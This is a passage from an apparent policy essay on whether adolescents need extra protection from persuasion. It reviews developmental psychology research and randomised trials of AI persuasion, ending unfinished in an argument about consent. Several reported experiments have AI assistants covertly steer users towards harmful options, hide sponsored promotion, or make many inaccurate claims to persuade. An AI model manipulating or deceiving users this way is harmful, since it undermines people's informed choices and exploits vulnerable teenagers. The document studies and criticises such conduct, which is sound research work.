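The advertising experiments did not settle whether Dana needs more protection than her mother. Developmental psychologists have often compared adolescents with adults, but on general abilities such as reasoning, self-restraint and standing up to friends. Their participants mostly answered questionnaires, played games or took memory tests, and did not look at adverts, so applying the results to persuasion requires an extra inference. Lawyers have used much the same findings to argue both for giving adolescents more say and for protecting them.

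### The maturity gap

Adolescents seem to reason as well as adults some years before they can match adults' self-restraint, a lag psychologists call the maturity gap. Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Adolescents’ Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, looked for this gap in 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 from China, Colombia, Cyprus, India, Italy, Jordan, Kenya, the Philippines, Sweden, Thailand and the United States. They recruited volunteers in cities, and staff tested each person individually for two hours.

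The researchers combined three tests into a score for cognitive capacity, which underlies logical thinking. Participants repeated strings of digits backwards, did a working-memory task and produced as many words as they could in a minute. Four other measures made up a score for psychosocial maturity, the ability to restrain oneself when something is emotional, exciting or risky:

- a questionnaire about going along with friends
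- choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later
- a gambling game in which players had to learn to avoid the losing decks of cards
- a puzzle, on which the researchers timed how long people thought before their first move

Cognitive capacity rose steeply from age 10 and changed little after about 16. In the combined sample, psychosocial maturity rose in a straight line across the whole age range, but in the United States it rose through the teens and flattened in the twenties.

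The findings on cognitive capacity were much more consistent across countries than those on psychosocial maturity. Icenogle and colleagues found that cognitive capacity rose until about age 16 in every country except Jordan. Psychosocial maturity had no significant relationship with age in Jordan or Kenya, and in Colombia it declined after the mid-twenties. The researchers had expected some variation, because cultures differ in how much self-control they demand of young people. A law based on the premise that self-restraint develops late therefore has better support in some countries than in others.

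The age of 16 is also only approximate. Medical Xpress (2023) reported on a study of more than 10,000 people aged 8 to 35, which used 23 measures of executive function, the mental skills people use to plan, concentrate and control their impulses. Performance improved quickly from 10 to 15 and slightly from 15 to 18, and settled at an adult level between 18 and 20. A sample that large can detect small gains, so the two studies may not conflict. At 16, Dana would probably score slightly below an adult on such tests.

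Icenogle and colleagues compared people of different ages rather than following the same people as they grew up. According to *A longitudinal study of adolescent-to-young adult executive function development* (2025), very few researchers have tracked self-regulation in the same people beyond middle childhood. Its review of earlier work also notes that improvements in self-regulation tend to be modest and may depend on how researchers measure them.

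### Hot and cold decisions

People make cold decisions calmly, with time to think and nobody pressing for an answer. They make hot decisions when they are rushed, emotional or under social pressure. Icenogle and colleagues argue that cold decisions depend mainly on cognitive capacity and hot ones mainly on psychosocial maturity.

Dana's decision is near the cold end if she reads an enlistment contract at the kitchen table, with a parent beside her and a week to decide. It is near the hot end if she answers a chat assistant at midnight, after it has told her that she is pretty and that the discount ends in ten minutes. The British Army's adverts on exam results day fall somewhere in between, because a 16-year-old would have months to decide about joining but might first take an interest while upset about a grade.

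The same choice can also become more emotionally charged. A contract that Dana could have read at home is harder for her to judge in a recruiter's office where two of her friends have just signed. Persuaders often choose the time, place and wording, so they have some control over which of her abilities she'll need.

Icenogle and colleagues propose an age limit of perhaps 16 for decisions in which time pressure, emotion and coercion are unlikely to interfere with judgement, and a limit of 18 or later for decisions in which they might. This is a reasonable reading of the results, but the researchers measured self-restraint in one-to-one sessions, with no friends present and no stakes comparable to enlistment. They inferred how adolescents would behave under pressure or strong emotion from a questionnaire, two games and a set of choices about rewards.

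### Taking risks in front of friends

In other experiments, researchers have tried to create the hot conditions directly. For *Peer influence on risk taking, risk preference, and risky decision making*, Gardner and Steinberg (2005) recruited 306 people in three age groups: 13 to 16, 18 to 22, and 24 or over. They randomly assigned them to take part either alone or with two others of their own age. In a driving game, players gained points by keeping a car moving after a traffic light turned yellow, but lost them if they waited too long and crashed.

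*Age Differences in Resistance to Peer Influence* (Steinberg and Monahan, 2007) summarises the finding that the presence of peers doubled risky behaviour among the adolescents, raised it by half among the students, and made no difference to the adults.

Later work suggests the effect is much smaller. *Effects of peer observation on risky decision-making in adolescence* (2022) pooled 53 research reports with more than 5,000 participants. Being watched by peers increased adolescents' risk-taking by an average of 0.16 standard deviations. If risk-taking follows a bell curve, the average adolescent watched by peers took more risks than about 56% of those who were not watched, compared with 50% if being watched had no effect. The increase was significant only when the peers also expressed a liking for risk.

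Some experiments have found no increase in risk-taking with peers present. *Explore with Me* found that adolescents took fewer risks when peers were watching. In *Adolescent Risk-Taking*, Elfield (2014) had 12- to 16-year-olds and adults play Gardner and Steinberg's game in front of two friends, and found no significant difference between the age groups. Her results closely matched the original results for white participants, which suggests that the doubling did not apply equally to everyone in the 2005 sample.

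It is also unclear how well behaviour in a driving game predicts behaviour outside the laboratory. Defoe, Dubas and colleagues (2019), in *Is the Peer Presence Effect … only Present in Males?*, point out that most researchers in this field never checked whether people who took risks in their tasks also took them in real life. The games resemble marketing even less than they resemble real-life risk-taking, so a teenager who drives recklessly in a game to impress her friends may still judge skincare marketing sensibly.

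*The Influence of Different Kinds of Incentives on Decision-Making and Cognitive Control*, a review, describes experiments in which the effect disappeared when someone slightly older joined the group or when the adolescent's mother was there. This is some evidence for involving a parent while a recruiter is still talking to a student, as Benjamin Lynde argued in the Georgia case, and not only when the form needs a signature.

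Brain scans offer a possible explanation for the peer effect, but they add little evidence about adverts. Temple University's *Study finds presence of peers heightens teen sensitivity to rewards* (2011) describes how Jason Chein and Laurence Steinberg scanned adolescents and adults while they decided whether to stop at yellow lights in a driving game. Researchers can't calculate from these scans how much more likely a teenager is to buy a cleanser or fill in an enlistment form. To do that, they would have to measure what teenagers do after seeing an advert.

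### Whose opinions change their minds

Friends can also influence an adolescent who is alone, because she knows what they do and think. *A meta-analysis of susceptibility to peer influence effects in adolescence* (2025) pooled 79 experimental reports, with more than 9,500 participants, on risky, helpful and antisocial behaviour. The average effect was 0.47 standard deviations, about three times the effect of being watched. Adolescents changed their behaviour more after seeing peers do something than when peers were merely present or gave feedback.

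This is closer to how marketing works, since an influencer who uses a product on camera is showing viewers what to do. But viewers may not respond to an influencer as they would to a friend. *An Experimental Study on the Influence of Friends and Popular Peers* (Slagter, da Silva Pinho and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which adolescents mainly wanted information from their friends and had little interest in what popular classmates did. It also notes that cautious peers can make adolescents more cautious.

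Steinberg and Monahan asked 3,676 people aged 10 to 30 how easily their friends swayed them. Each person read ten pairs of statements and chose the one in each pair that described them better. In one pair, the first statement was about people who go along with friends to keep them happy, and the second was about people who refuse. The sample included serious young offenders as well as people from ordinary neighbourhoods. Resistance to friends' influence rose between 14 and 18, with little sign of growth before or after.

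That seems to contradict the study of 11 countries, which used the same questionnaire and found a straight-line rise up to age 30. However, the questionnaire was only one of four measures in that study's score, so the later gains may have come from other abilities, such as waiting for a larger reward.

The questionnaire records how people see themselves, which may not predict what they do. Researchers asked a group of about 475 adolescents about legal decisions, such as whether to confess to the police, and then told them that their friends advised the opposite. Those who had described themselves as resistant were only slightly less likely to change their minds (correlation −0.08).

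In *Social Influence on Risk Perception During Adolescence*, Knoll, Magis-Weinberg and colleagues (2015) observed people changing their judgements of risk. They asked 563 visitors to London's Science Museum to rate the risk of everyday acts, such as crossing a road while texting, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each visitor then saw a randomly generated rating, presented as coming from a group of teenagers or adults, and rated the act again.

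| Age | Share of the gap people closed | Change after seeing a rating 4 points higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8–11 | 33% | 1.3 points |
| 12–14 | 27% | 1.1 points |
| 15–18 | 18% | 0.7 points |
| 19–25 | 12% | 0.5 points |
| 26–59 | 7% | 0.3 points |

Teenagers' ratings influenced 12- to 14-year-olds more than adults' ratings did. Among 15- to 18-year-olds, the source of the ratings made no significant difference, and adults had more influence on every other age group. The study included only 68 participants aged 12 to 14 and 52 aged 15 to 18, so the finding about whether teenagers or adults had more influence is less secure than the finding that social influence declines with age. *Age-related differences in social influence on risk perception*, a follow-up with 590 people, again found that influence fell from late childhood to late adolescence.

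It may have been reasonable for participants to change their minds in this experiment. They would never meet the people behind the ratings, so they had no reason to fear rejection. Knoll and colleagues suggest that younger people may have treated the ratings as useful information because they had less experience of the situations. Relying on other people's opinions in this way is often sensible, but it makes young people easier to mislead with invented ones, like the ratings in this experiment.

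Foulkes, Leung and colleagues (2018), in *Age differences in the prosocial influence effect*, used almost the same method to study helpfulness. They asked 755 museum visitors how likely they were to do things like raising money for charity, then showed them made-up averages of other people's answers. The three groups aged 8 to 18 changed their answers, but the two adult groups did not. The result was the same whether the averages supposedly came from adolescents or adults.

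The researchers conclude that young people's openness to influence can do good. But they measured only how far visitors' answers moved, not in which direction, and some visitors could have moved toward a made-up average that was lower than their own answer. The answers were also hypothetical, and people may help less than they say they would.

Experiments that recorded the direction of social influence found changes both ways. In *Social influence in adolescence as a double-edged sword*, adolescents decided how much to share with someone else and then saw a peer's choice. After a selfish example, 46% of those who had given something reduced their gift. After a fair one, 50% of those who had given less than 5 increased it, and the average gift rose by 0.95 from about 2.7. Older adolescents were less likely to change their gift in either case. The openness to influence that helps a vaping company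 would therefore also help a charity or an anti-bullying campaign, and a rule that protected adolescents from all influence would block all three.

### Competence to consent to treatment and research

Medical researchers have asked whether a young person understands a particular choice well enough to make it. In 1982 the psychologists Lois Weithorn and Susan Campbell gave hypothetical treatment decisions to 96 people aged 9, 14, 18 and 21. The 14-year-olds generally understood the options and reasoned about them as well as the adults did. The 9-year-olds did worse on both, though they tended to make similar choices.

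Irma Hein and her colleagues in the Netherlands later studied real decisions. *Key factors in children's competence to consent to clinical research* reports on 161 patients aged 6 to 18 whom hospitals had invited to join one of 13 medical studies. In an interview of 15 to 20 minutes, the researchers explained the study and assessed each patient's ability to understand the information, appreciate what it meant for them, reason about the options and express a choice.

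*Feasibility of an Assessment Tool for Children’s Competence to Consent* reports that children over 11.2 years were generally competent to consent and those under 9.2 were not. The paper's own pilot study, on genetic tests that predict disease, found similar ages of 11.8 and 10.0. *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children* recommends treating children as competent to consent to research from age 12, but also requiring a parent's consent until they reach adulthood.

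These ages are well below 16 partly because Icenogle and colleagues looked for the age at which adolescents match adults, whereas a competence interview tests whether a child understands enough to make the decision. A 12-year-old can meet that minimum and still reason less well than the average adult, because many adults far exceed it. *Medical decision-making in children and adolescents* describes competence as a skill that grows with age, because the abilities behind it mature at different times.

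The conditions were also about as cold as researchers could make them. An ethics board had approved the research, the parents had agreed to the interview, and someone explained the study to the child and checked what the child had understood. Dana had none of this help when she tapped "agree" on the video app's terms. The results suggest that she could understand profiling if someone explained it properly, so it is worth explaining. They don't show how well she would resist a sales pitch, because the interviewers weren't selling anything.

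### The psychologists' two court positions

The American Psychological Association has used research of this kind to support positions that seemed to conflict. In the US Supreme Court case *Hodgson v. Minnesota* (1990), it opposed a law requiring doctors to notify a minor's parents before an abortion. It argued that by about 14 most adolescents could make such a decision as competently as adults, which fits Weithorn and Campbell's results. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), it opposed the death penalty for crimes committed before the age of 18, arguing that adolescents are more impulsive than adults and more open to peer pressure.

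The court abolished the juvenile death penalty by five votes to four. In his dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia objected that the association had taken "precisely the opposite position before this very Court". If a 14-year-old girl was mature enough to decide about an abortion without her parents, he saw no reason to think a 17-year-old was too immature to be fully responsible for a murder.

Steinberg and other psychologists replied in 2009 that deciding whether to have an abortion and deciding whether to commit a crime involve different abilities. A girl considering an abortion can usually take some time and talk to a doctor, so she can decide fairly calmly. Adolescents often commit crimes on impulse and with other people around. The psychologists supported this with a study of more than 900 people aged 10 to 30. According to *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility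 in the Latin American Context*, the study found that reasoning and memory matured by 16, but self-control did not mature until the twenties. Icenogle and colleagues designed their study in 11 countries to replicate it.

The reply shows that the association's positions can both be true, but this depends on how the decisions are classified, which neither study tested. Christopher Simmons, the 17-year-old in the death penalty case, had discussed the murder with friends beforehand and told them they could get away with it because they were minors. It is hard to call the murder a sudden impulse, although boasting to friends is itself a kind of social pressure. A pregnant 15-year-old may be frightened, short of time and under pressure from a boyfriend, and whether her decision is cold depends a good deal on the clinic.

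The same is true of persuasion. Senator Kelly could cite the evidence on reasoning to argue that a 17-year-old can weigh a military career, while opponents of the Georgia Guard's campaign could cite the evidence on self-restraint to argue against following the same student's phone home. Both could be right, because the first argument is about what the student can decide and the second about the conditions in which a recruiter approaches her.

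### Differences between individuals, and between teenagers and adults

An age limit applies equally to everyone of the same age, but people of the same age differ a great deal. In Steinberg and Monahan's sample from ordinary neighbourhoods, 16-year-olds averaged 3.16 on the four-point scale of resistance to peers, and people aged 23 or over averaged 3.46. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen 16-year-old would score higher than a randomly chosen adult nearly one time in three. In the 11-country study, the age trend accounted for only about 9% of the variation in psychosocial maturity.

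Some of this variation is measurement error, since a short questionnaire or a card game captures character only roughly. But any fixed limit will still deny a choice to some adolescents who could handle it and leave some adults unprotected. Testing people individually, as Hein's team did, avoids this problem. It takes at least a quarter of an hour per person, though, which is practical in a hospital but hardly for every advert.

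Adults are also open to influence, in some experiments more than adolescents. In *Adolescent and adult risk-taking in virtual social contexts*, Haddad, Harrison and colleagues (2014) had 40 adolescents and 28 adults gamble on a wheel of fortune, sometimes after advice from fictitious peers. On the riskiest gambles, both groups tended to follow advice to take the risk, adults more than adolescents. But the adolescents took more risks than the adults when they thought peers were watching, and they tended to resist advice to play safe.

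The experiment had so few participants that it is weak evidence about either group, but it is a reminder that susceptibility isn't a single trait that everyone outgrows. Most of the studies suggest that adolescents are on average somewhat easier to sway than adults, particularly before 15, which supports extra care with younger users. But the case against exploiting someone's embarrassment at midnight doesn't depend on that difference, because the same message could work on Dana's mother.

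## What experiments show about AI persuasion

Researchers know more about how AI persuades adults than how it persuades adolescents, because nearly every randomised trial of AI persuasion has recruited adults, usually from online panels that pay people to take part.

### Training, facts and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest such studies. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models, the newest from spring 2025, about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the model argued for it. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation, so an effect of 10 points means that people agreed 10 points more with the model's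 position, on average, than they otherwise would have.

The conversations typically lasted nine minutes and had an average effect of 9.4 points. People who talked with GPT-4o moved 41% further than people who read a 200-word message it had written, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

To make chatbots more persuasive, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of freely available models. One small model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of the much larger GPT-4o. Commercial models, which their developers had already trained extensively, gained about 0.6 points.

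The researchers also tried eight persuasion strategies. Instructing models to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. Strategies that led models to make more checkable claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points per additional claim.

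A later experiment supports the idea that the amount of information matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite competitive debaters and found that the AI moved people 4.6 points further. The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half to write each one, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had since had coaching.

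But the information was often wrong. In the 2025 study, an automated fact-checker that the researchers had validated against professionals rated 81% of all claims as accurate. When the most persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of them would be inaccurate.

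The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims, but they can still mislead a listener who has no time to check 22 of them.

### How much personal details add

Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalisation in three ways. They gave the model a participant's initial rating and the reasons for it, trained models on conversations labelled with details such as age, gender and party, and used the same kinds of information to choose between replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

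An earlier debate experiment seemed to show that personal details mattered much more. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated a social or political question for about ten minutes with either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants had 81% higher odds of moving closer to their opponent's view if they faced GPT-4 with these details than if they faced a person without them. When GPT-4 and the human opponent were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time.

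The article originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal details than without them. The researchers withdrew that claim in September 2026 because of a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) puts the odds of persuasion 49% higher with the details, with a margin of error from 3% lower to 128% higher. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 with personal details was more persuasive than human debaters, but not that the details were the reason. It also can't rule out that they helped a lot.

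Several differences between the two studies could explain why their headline figures are so far apart:

- **Baseline.** The 81% compares GPT-4 with people, whereas the 0.43 points compares chatbots that had personal data with chatbots that did not.
- **Measure.** A large change in odds can correspond to a modest change in opinion. In a simpler analysis, the debate result came to 0.36 points on a five-point scale, about 9% of the scale's range.
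- **Length.** GPT-4 had instructions to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. With no room for a mass of facts, choosing the right argument for the listener may have mattered more.
- **Topic.** GPT-4's advantage with the details was clear on questions where people held weak or moderate opinions, but not on those where they held strong ones. Hackenburg's team averaged over hundreds of issues.

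Other studies have also had mixed results. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's personality or values could influence their attitudes and intentions. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports that personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one study but not in another. In both studies, appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. A company risks this mismatch if it relies on guesses about its users or on a false birth year like Dana's.

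Personal data probably makes a chatbot's arguments slightly more persuasive on average. The 0.43 points measures only what having that data in advance adds, because a chatbot without a profile can still use everything the user types. It does not measure how much a chatbot gains by responding to what people reveal during the conversation.

Personalisation may also have effects that don't appear in a single conversation. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days. Those with personalised models sought advice and shared information differently from the others.

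### Chatbots with a hidden aim

In the political experiments, the chatbot argued openly for a position. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants that pretended to be helping. In the study, 233 adults considered hypothetical decisions about money, such as which product to buy, or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant and rated them again.

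In the emotional scenarios, 42% of decisions shifted towards a harmful option after a conversation with a manipulative assistant, compared with 13% with a neutral one. In the financial scenarios, about 60% shifted with a manipulative assistant. The paper's summary puts the figure for the neutral assistant at 36% and its results section at 28%, but the gap is large either way. Giving the assistant a list of established psychological tactics made little difference, so a company would not need expertise in manipulation to get this effect.

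Most participants found the manipulative assistants helpful. Fewer than one in ten of those given emotional scenarios mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, though the researchers hadn't asked about this directly. The choices had no real consequences, and people may be more careful with their own money or friendships. The researchers also excluded people whose health might make them vulnerable to distress, and these people could be easier to manipulate.

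In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to pick an ebook to receive. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
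| --- | --- | --- |
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22% | 3% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 27% | 4% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61% | 18% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | 35% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 41% | 10% |

Moving from a search page to a chat window made little difference, but telling the chatbot to persuade had a large effect. The warning and labels reduced that effect by about six percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Hiding the persuasion made it less effective but harder to spot.

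The participants were choosing between free books, and when the researchers offered them a dollar instead, most took the dollar. The experiment shows that a chatbot can redirect a choice between similar products. It provides less evidence about whether a chatbot can create a desire to spend. Dana already wants something for her acne, so she is in much the same position as these participants.

Warnings may work better in political conversations. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a UK trial of 1,500 people in which disclosing that a chatbot was meant to persuade them reduced its effect. The shopping trial's warning also disclosed that the chatbot would promote some products, so disclosure alone doesn't explain the difference. The reason may be that people have a reason to defend a political opinion but little reason to reject a book that sounds good.

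### Persuasion in everyday use

In most of these trials, researchers paid people to have the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers recruited 3,160 American voters to use a general-purpose assistant. For eight weeks, some used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation.

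By the end, the hidden persuasion had shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Among other participants, a single openly persuasive conversation shifted opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. Four in ten people given the version with hidden persuasion never saw it mention basic income. Among those who did, the estimated effect was still only 0.07, perhaps because the remarks were so brief. Users also rated this version as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

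Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because people seldom start political conversations with a chatbot. This is reassuring about a general assistant that tries to bring politics into a chat about recipes, but less so about a shop's assistant or a college's AI recruiter, whose users have already raised the subject of the persuasion. The West Point system was also meant to start conversations itself.

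### What adolescents prefer in a chatbot

The closest experiment on this subject with adolescents tested how a chatbot's style affects their trust in it. In *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, December 2025), 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15, each with a parent, read two short transcripts in random order. The parents read them too. In each transcript, a student's group has ignored their ideas for a school project, and a chatbot encourages the student to talk to the group.

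One chatbot has a "relational" style. It uses the first person, says it cares and promises "I've got your back no matter what happens". The other has a "transparent" style, which is polite but more impersonal. It points out that AI doesn't have feelings and refers to research findings or to what many students feel.

Among those who expressed a preference, 67% of adolescents and 53% of parents chose the relational chatbot, which claimed to care. Parents were more cautious than their children, with 29% choosing the transparent chatbot compared with 14% of adolescents. The rest of each group liked both equally. These figures leave out 27 adolescents who didn't want to talk to either.

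The adolescents also rated each chatbot from 1 to 5:

| Rating | Relational | Transparent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likeable | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Human-like | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Can be trusted | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Emotionally close | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Helpful | 4.3 | 3.9 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the relational style increased trust and made the chatbot seem more human, but that adolescents found the two styles similarly helpful. The evidence for similar helpfulness is weak. The styles differed slightly more in average helpfulness than in trust, and the helpfulness difference was non-significant only in a statistical model that adjusted for the adolescents' background. The results for closeness and seeming human are firmer.

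Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had worse family relationships, according to their parents, than those who preferred the transparent one. They also reported more stress and anxiety. Only about 35 adolescents preferred the transparent style, so these comparisons are imprecise. The comparisons don't show that loneliness or anxiety causes the preference, but they are a reason to worry that a warm sales assistant would appeal most to adolescents who are stressed, anxious or have poor family relationships.

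The transcripts differed in several ways, so it is unclear which feature mattered. A chatbot could be warm and still say plainly that it has no feelings, and adolescents might like it just as well. More importantly, the participants read someone else's conversation instead of having their own. Neither chatbot was selling anything, and the researchers did not measure whether trust made anyone more likely to follow advice.

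Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, had 770 Italian adults talk to a chatbot once a week for four weeks. Most kept their convictions, but those who trusted AI more reported changing their views more. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, and people who are easily persuaded may also be more trusting to begin with.

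### What teenagers report

Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* summarizes a 2026 national survey of 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 about their conversations with chatbots. Among those who had used one, 85% did so for entertainment, 66% for advice, 60% for friendship and 49% for emotional or mental health support. In these conversations, a teenager might well reveal something a marketer could use.

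According to the survey's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Why Young Teens Are Vulnerable to Conversational AI*, 32.3% said a chatbot had asked for personal information that made them uncomfortable, 23.1% said they had felt manipulated or pressured, and 14.7% said they had encountered messages encouraging self-harm. Overall, 47.1% reported at least one of 13 kinds of harm, and 13-year-olds reported most kinds more often than older teenagers.

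Accounts of the survey differ on whether the 47.1% is a share of all the teenagers or only of those who had used a chatbot. Gallagher (2026), in *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions*, treats it as a share of users, which makes more sense because the others had no chatbot experiences to report. That would be about 28% of all the teenagers surveyed.

The survey is useful evidence of what teenagers encounter, but it can't show whether chatbots persuade them, because it did not compare similar teenagers with and without a chatbot or measure their opinions before and after. Whether teenagers felt manipulated is also a poor measure of whether they were. In the shopping experiment, only 22% of people with the openly persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, though it had changed a much larger share of choices. Teenagers in the survey could likewise have been persuaded without noticing, or felt pressured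 by a chatbot and ignored it.

### From adults to minors

As of December 2026, no published randomised trial appears to have measured how far an AI system can change minors' opinions, purchases or career plans. The nearest evidence comes from health care. *Evidence and Future Directions for Pediatric Health Care Chatbots* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found only nine studies that measured health-related results, three of them with AI-based chatbots. Two of the nine were randomised trials, and in both, parents rather than children used the chatbot.

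One of those trials was about the HPV vaccine, which protects against a virus that can cause cancer. Girls whose parents used the chatbot were almost four times as likely to get the vaccine or an appointment for it as girls whose parents had the usual care. The chatbot had a large effect on a real decision about a minor, but it did so by persuading adults.

In *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, Feng, Tian and colleagues (2025) reviewed 31 randomised trials of health chatbots and found a small average improvement in health behaviour of 0.11 standard deviations. The review covered adolescents and young adults, defined as people aged roughly 15 to 39, so it can't isolate the effect on minors.

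Judging from the adult trials, a persuasive chatbot would probably shift many older adolescents' views toward the position it argued for. They can follow an argument about as well as adults can, and ordinary adverts influence them. The trials are weaker evidence about 11-year-olds, who might not follow a long exchange full of statistics.

The size of the effect is much harder to predict. It could be larger than in adults, because adolescents tend to know less about the subject and are on average somewhat easier to sway. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's advantage over human persuaders was greater among people who knew less about the issue. *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (Qiu and Wang, 2025) also reports that the Chinese middle-school pupils interviewed generally trusted AI a good deal. But the effect could be smaller if teenagers get bored and leave,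 which participants in a paid study have less reason to do.

Even in adults, a change of opinion is a poor guide to behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that chatbots raised the share of people who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points, but found no evidence that their effects on attitudes matched their effects on behaviour. A trial that measured only how teenagers felt about the army would therefore not show how many would contact a recruiter.

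### What a ban on profiling would leave

If personalisation adds as little for adolescents as it did in the large UK study, a rule that banned only profiling would remove little of a chatbot's persuasive power. Taking 0.43 points off an average effect of 9.4 would leave about 95% of it. The shopping experiment also suggests this, because its chatbot successfully promoted books that the researchers had picked at random. A stronger rule would have to restrict what the chatbot may try to do, such as promoting a sponsor's product while appearing to give neutral advice.

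Profiling still matters for deciding who gets a message and when. Velez and colleagues' results suggest that the difficult part of AI persuasion is getting the right conversation started. A profile could help a recruiter or a shop do that, and could also help them find the teenagers who are most anxious or short of money. The trials of personalisation did not test these uses, because the researchers chose the participants and the topics.

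The effect of a ban would also depend on whether it covered what users say in the chat. If it applied only to data collected beforehand, the skincare assistant could still use everything Dana told it.

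## When a minor's or a parent's consent can justify persuasion

Dana told the skincare assistant about her acne unprompted, and the brand could argue that this was enough consent. The argument is stronger when a teenager has explicitly agreed to hear from a persuader. Suppose Dana, still sixteen, ticks a box reading "Yes, send me messages from colleges and academies" on a college-search site. A week later, a military academy's AI recruiter texts her. Like the system West Point ordered, it starts conversations as well as answering questions, and it adapts its messages to her behaviour. The academy judges the recruiter by how many applications are completed.

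### One tick and the three conditions

Capacity is the easiest condition to meet. Agreeing to receive some texts is a small decision that Dana can make calmly, and the competence studies suggest that a 16-year-old can understand it if someone explains it. But she ticks the box once, on a quiet afternoon, and the messages arrive for months, some of them late at night after a bad race. Her ability to agree to the texts doesn't show that she can judge each one well when it comes. She also moves toward enlisting in small steps, and because no single reply commits her to anything, she may not think seriously about a military career until her application is nearly finished.

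Dana's consent is weakest on information. When she ticked the box, she could read that academies would write to her, but not that software would write the messages and start conversations, or how the academy would measure the software's success. The academy could have explained all this in three sentences. It couldn't have told her exactly what the messages would say, because the system composes them as it goes, but the same is true of a human recruiter.

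Ticking the box was voluntary, because Dana could have left it blank and still searched for colleges. Her choice would have been less voluntary if the site had hidden scholarships from students who refused. Stopping the messages later may be harder. By the third month, the recruiter has asked about her swimming and wished her luck before two competitions, so she may feel rude texting it STOP.

Her tick is therefore good consent to receiving information about how to apply, but poor consent to months of adaptive persuasion, mainly because nobody described that to her. A better form would fix much of this, but there are five reasons to think it would not fix all of it.

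### Agreeing to data use is not agreeing to be influenced

1. Consent permits only the act that the person agreed to.
2. Using someone's data and trying to change her mind are different acts.
3. Privacy forms ask only about the use of data.
4. So accepting a privacy form does not give anyone permission to try to change her mind.

A well-known Facebook experiment relied on such a form. For a week in January 2012, the company altered the feeds of 689,003 users to see whether a more cheerful or gloomier feed would affect the mood of their own posts. The 2014 paper reporting the results treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Users had agreed to let the company use their data, and the researchers took this as agreement to an attempt to change how they felt.

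The difficulty with the argument is that persuasion usually needs no permission. A stranger at a bus stop may tell Dana why she should join the army, and he doesn't wrong her if she is convinced. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, explain that open persuasion is respectful because it offers arguments or incentives that the other person can weigh, and leaves the decision to her. In their example, a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work later in summer can point out that shoppers stay out longer then, or offer overtime pay, and the staff can still refuse.

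So the academy did not wrong Dana just by making its case to her. But if it uses a tactic that does need permission, such as timing its messages for evenings when she feels low, a privacy form does not count as that permission.

### The persuader designs the request

1. A "yes" justifies what follows only if the request did not itself steer the person into agreeing.
2. The persuader chooses the wording, timing and layout of the request, and can test which version gets the most agreement.
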